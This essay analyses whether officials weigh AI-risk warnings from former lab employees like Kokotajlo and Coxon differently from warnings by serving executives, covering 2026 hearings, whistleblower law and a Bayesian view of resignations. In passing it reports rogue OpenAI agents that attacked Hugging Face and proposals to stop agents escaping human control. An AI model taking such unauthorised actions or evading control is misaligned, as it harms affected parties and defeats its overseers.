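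People who leave a frontier developer can usually speak more freely, and they may no longer profit when the company does. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, told senators on 30 September that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly so he could speak about the industry (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also said he left Google in 2023 so he could speak openly.

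In 2024, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage. A person who risks that much probably believes what he says, though he can still be wrong.

Kokotajlo still has interests of his own, because he runs a small research nonprofit that depends on donors. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, points out that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended more than $2 million for the nonprofit in 2025, and that Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic. The newsletter has no document showing that Tallinn directed anyone's statements. Still, a group whose donors worry about AI catastrophe would find it awkward to announce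 that the danger had passed.

People who leave a company also lose the power to act on their own advice. Kokotajlo recommended that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half, by recent estimates, to about 10%. Altman could order that cut at OpenAI immediately. An official who listens to a company may get its cooperation as well as its opinion, which is a practical reason to see the executive first, even if the former employee is equally reliable.

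Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and would have grown more than 64-fold since Kokotajlo left OpenAI. It would have grown by only about 17% between 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and 5 October, when he testified in New York.

Kokotajlo drew heavily on other people's evidence. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, testified at the same hearing. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) relies on Anthropic's own figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. An official who hears that figure from both Anthropic and Hobbhahn has still heard only one measurement.

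### What a former employee may tell an official

Two kinds of contract limit what former employees can say. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing company secrets, such as a training method or an unreleased model's test scores. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if they reveal nothing secret. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can give officials a forecast but may not be able to share the evidence behind it, which a sceptical official needs more than the forecast itself.

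In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking the law.

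The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute. Sayidali and her co-authors explain that federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but that protection for private-sector workers generally covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Similarly, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person give a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

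California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic. According to Sayidali and colleagues, that means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have struggled to show that it met that threshold.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports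 that Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Employees have some reason to be nervous about speaking out. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told the New York City Council that she had no part in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, and that the company has strong policies against retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether those researchers were trying to warn anyone. But weak protection affects which insiders officials hear from, because people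 who are only moderately worried have little reason to risk their jobs or shares.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his thread had 169 million views by 13 September. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and had found its safety work sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

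Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private, according to the Turkish text of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Only an insider could make this claim from experience, but his posts included no messages or memos to prove it. If he is right, the companies resemble ExxonMobil, whose leaders said less in public than its scientists knew, and Sacks is wrong to say that Anthropic exaggerates its fears for profit.

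A single resignation with a public warning is weak evidence of danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning this way in a given year even if there is no serious danger. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the danger were real and each had a 1% chance, at least one such resignation would be almost certain. An official who put the probability of serious danger at 20%, and then learned only that there had been at least one such resignation, should raise that estimate to about 22%. The number of resignations would be more informative, because the expected number is about two a year without serious danger and about ten with it.

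The responses of Coxon's colleagues are better evidence, since they had seen similar things and chosen to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

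A US senator cited the thread within 15 hours and a governor within 16, according to Amuse on X. The White House was less receptive. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* on 14 September that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Two days later, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

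Sacks's argument, as Amuse on X relays it from the *All-In* podcast, relied on the fact that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. That shows Coxon had talked to the newspaper beforehand, as is normal for an exclusive interview. A later report by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, is more awkward for Coxon. It claimed that a communications firm had helped arrange his media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm*, although he had answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

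If the report is right, officials have reason to trust Coxon's account of his own campaign less, but little reason to change their estimate of the danger. Pirate Wires did not challenge his claims about risk, and senior people at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said. Sacks could reply that their agreement is part of the same campaign, but it would be odd for a company that wanted to look like the responsible choice to arrange for a departing employee to call it irresponsible.

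Sacks had a better point about the content of Coxon's warning. Coxon revealed no hidden incident. According to Amuse on X, when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." His warning was mainly a forecast, and officials could not check it any more easily than Amodei's.

### Hinton and Kokotajlo in Congress

On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing for members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He explained that many researchers now expected superintelligence within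 a few years. Hinton had left Google three years earlier, so he had to rely on other people's forecasts.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who attended, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). He said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of the last few minutes in which people could gain meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy also asked the Senate to fast-track a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control. The request needed unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

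The briefing produced no transcript or sworn testimony, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, so it is hard to tell whether Hinton changed anyone's mind. Most of those who came may have agreed with him already.

The Senate hearing on 30 September is better documented. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman was invited but declined (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Nobody represented OpenAI, so the senators discussed an attack by its agents with a former employee of the company, two outside evaluators, a law professor and a cybersecurity executive.

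Their warnings were close to what people still at the companies had said:

| Subject | Serving at a developer | Former employee | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will automate AI research | Altman: an automated researcher by March 2028 | Kokotajlo: "about 50% chance by end of 2028" | Hobbhahn: possible within two years |
| Loss of control | Hubinger: more than a 10% chance of extinction this decade | Coxon: "more likely than not that humanity loses control" | Hobbhahn: "Next time, we may not be so lucky" |
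| What to do | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI: a coordinated slowdown and state intervention | Hinton: "We need to slow down" | Chris Painter, METR: more public reporting of incidents |

Altman's target for automated research, March 2028, was slightly earlier than the date by which Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, gave it a 50% probability. A target isn't quite the same claim as a probability, but an official who found Kokotajlo alarmist would have to explain why OpenAI planned to automate research sooner. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his call on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, and wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for what was coming (RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*).

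Officials also gave these speakers answers similar to those they gave AI companies. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." In October, after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for pacing, Scott Kupor of the president's task force made the same objection to a broad slowdown. Liu reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted at the hearing that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents run free.

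Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting. Kokotajlo had also asked for more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises. Hawley mostly pressed his own idea, that developers should pay for the damage their products cause.

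### Former insiders and companies in the same room

The New York City Council came closest to comparing former employees' testimony directly with the companies'. On 5 October it heard Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as well as representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The former employees said more about the size of the risk. When Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to quantify the worst case, Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that neither a 1% nor a 20% chance of catastrophe would be remotely acceptable. Menin called the companies' answers "troubling at best".

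Dwyer's answer may have been more honest, since nobody knows how to measure that probability. But Menin's frustration suggests that representing a company doesn't guarantee a witness a better reception. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing*, 2026). The witnesses' technical knowledge didn't depend on their job status, either. Anthropic sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three sent policy staff. Coxon probably knew more than they did about how models are trained.

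The council has introduced bills on whistleblower protection and a city-run "kill switch". Dugan says they were already under consideration when the witnesses spoke, so the testimony can't have prompted them.

### Outsiders who influenced officials

Older evidence suggests that people who don't work for a developer can get a hearing from officials. In September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, and former employees of Google and Meta. Toner told senators that people inside the companies took the prospect of human-level AI much more seriously than the public realised. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

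Insiders' complaints about their contracts had a clearer effect. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements with its staff. Senator Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements that August and introduced his whistleblower bill the following May. The complaint may have had more effect than a forecast would have because it concerned documents that a senator could ask to see.

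In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Ernst raised the same objection at Kokotajlo's hearing more than a year later.

Academics had more success in California. When the governor signed SB 53 in 2025, his office presented the law as a response to the report he had asked them for. They did not need access to unreleased models to write it, so their success counts against the idea that officials listen only to people with technical access. But they had standing because the governor had chosen them, so their success is not evidence about scientists whom no official has asked. Anthropic also supported the law, which may have helped.

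Influence is hard to trace when large developers and safety advocates support the same measures. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both groups already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that in November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Kokotajlo, Hinton and Anthropic had all warned about such systems, so a legislator could adopt the rules without deciding which of them to believe.

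### Limits of the comparison

These speakers differed in much more than their jobs. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and Coxon was unknown until the night he resigned. Amodei wanted developers to pace themselves with government help, while Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Their audiences differed too, since Sanders's guests were almost all Democrats and executives spoke directly to the White House. They all spoke within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack, which had already alarmed officials.

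On this evidence, an official's party and views on China seem to predict the response to a warning better than the speaker's position does. Trump dismissed warnings from both serving executives and former employees, and Democrats were receptive to both. But there are only a handful of cases, and there is no record of the private conversations in which the speaker's position might matter most.

A better study would follow the same people over time. In July 2026, serving employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in their own names. Presumably many of them had current technical knowledge, but unlike an executive, they couldn't commit their companies to anything. If some of them later resign and take the same argument to Congress, a researcher could compare the replies they got before and after they resigned. In the first few weeks, their knowledge and message would hardly have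 changed, but they might be better known, because a resignation attracts more news coverage than a signature.
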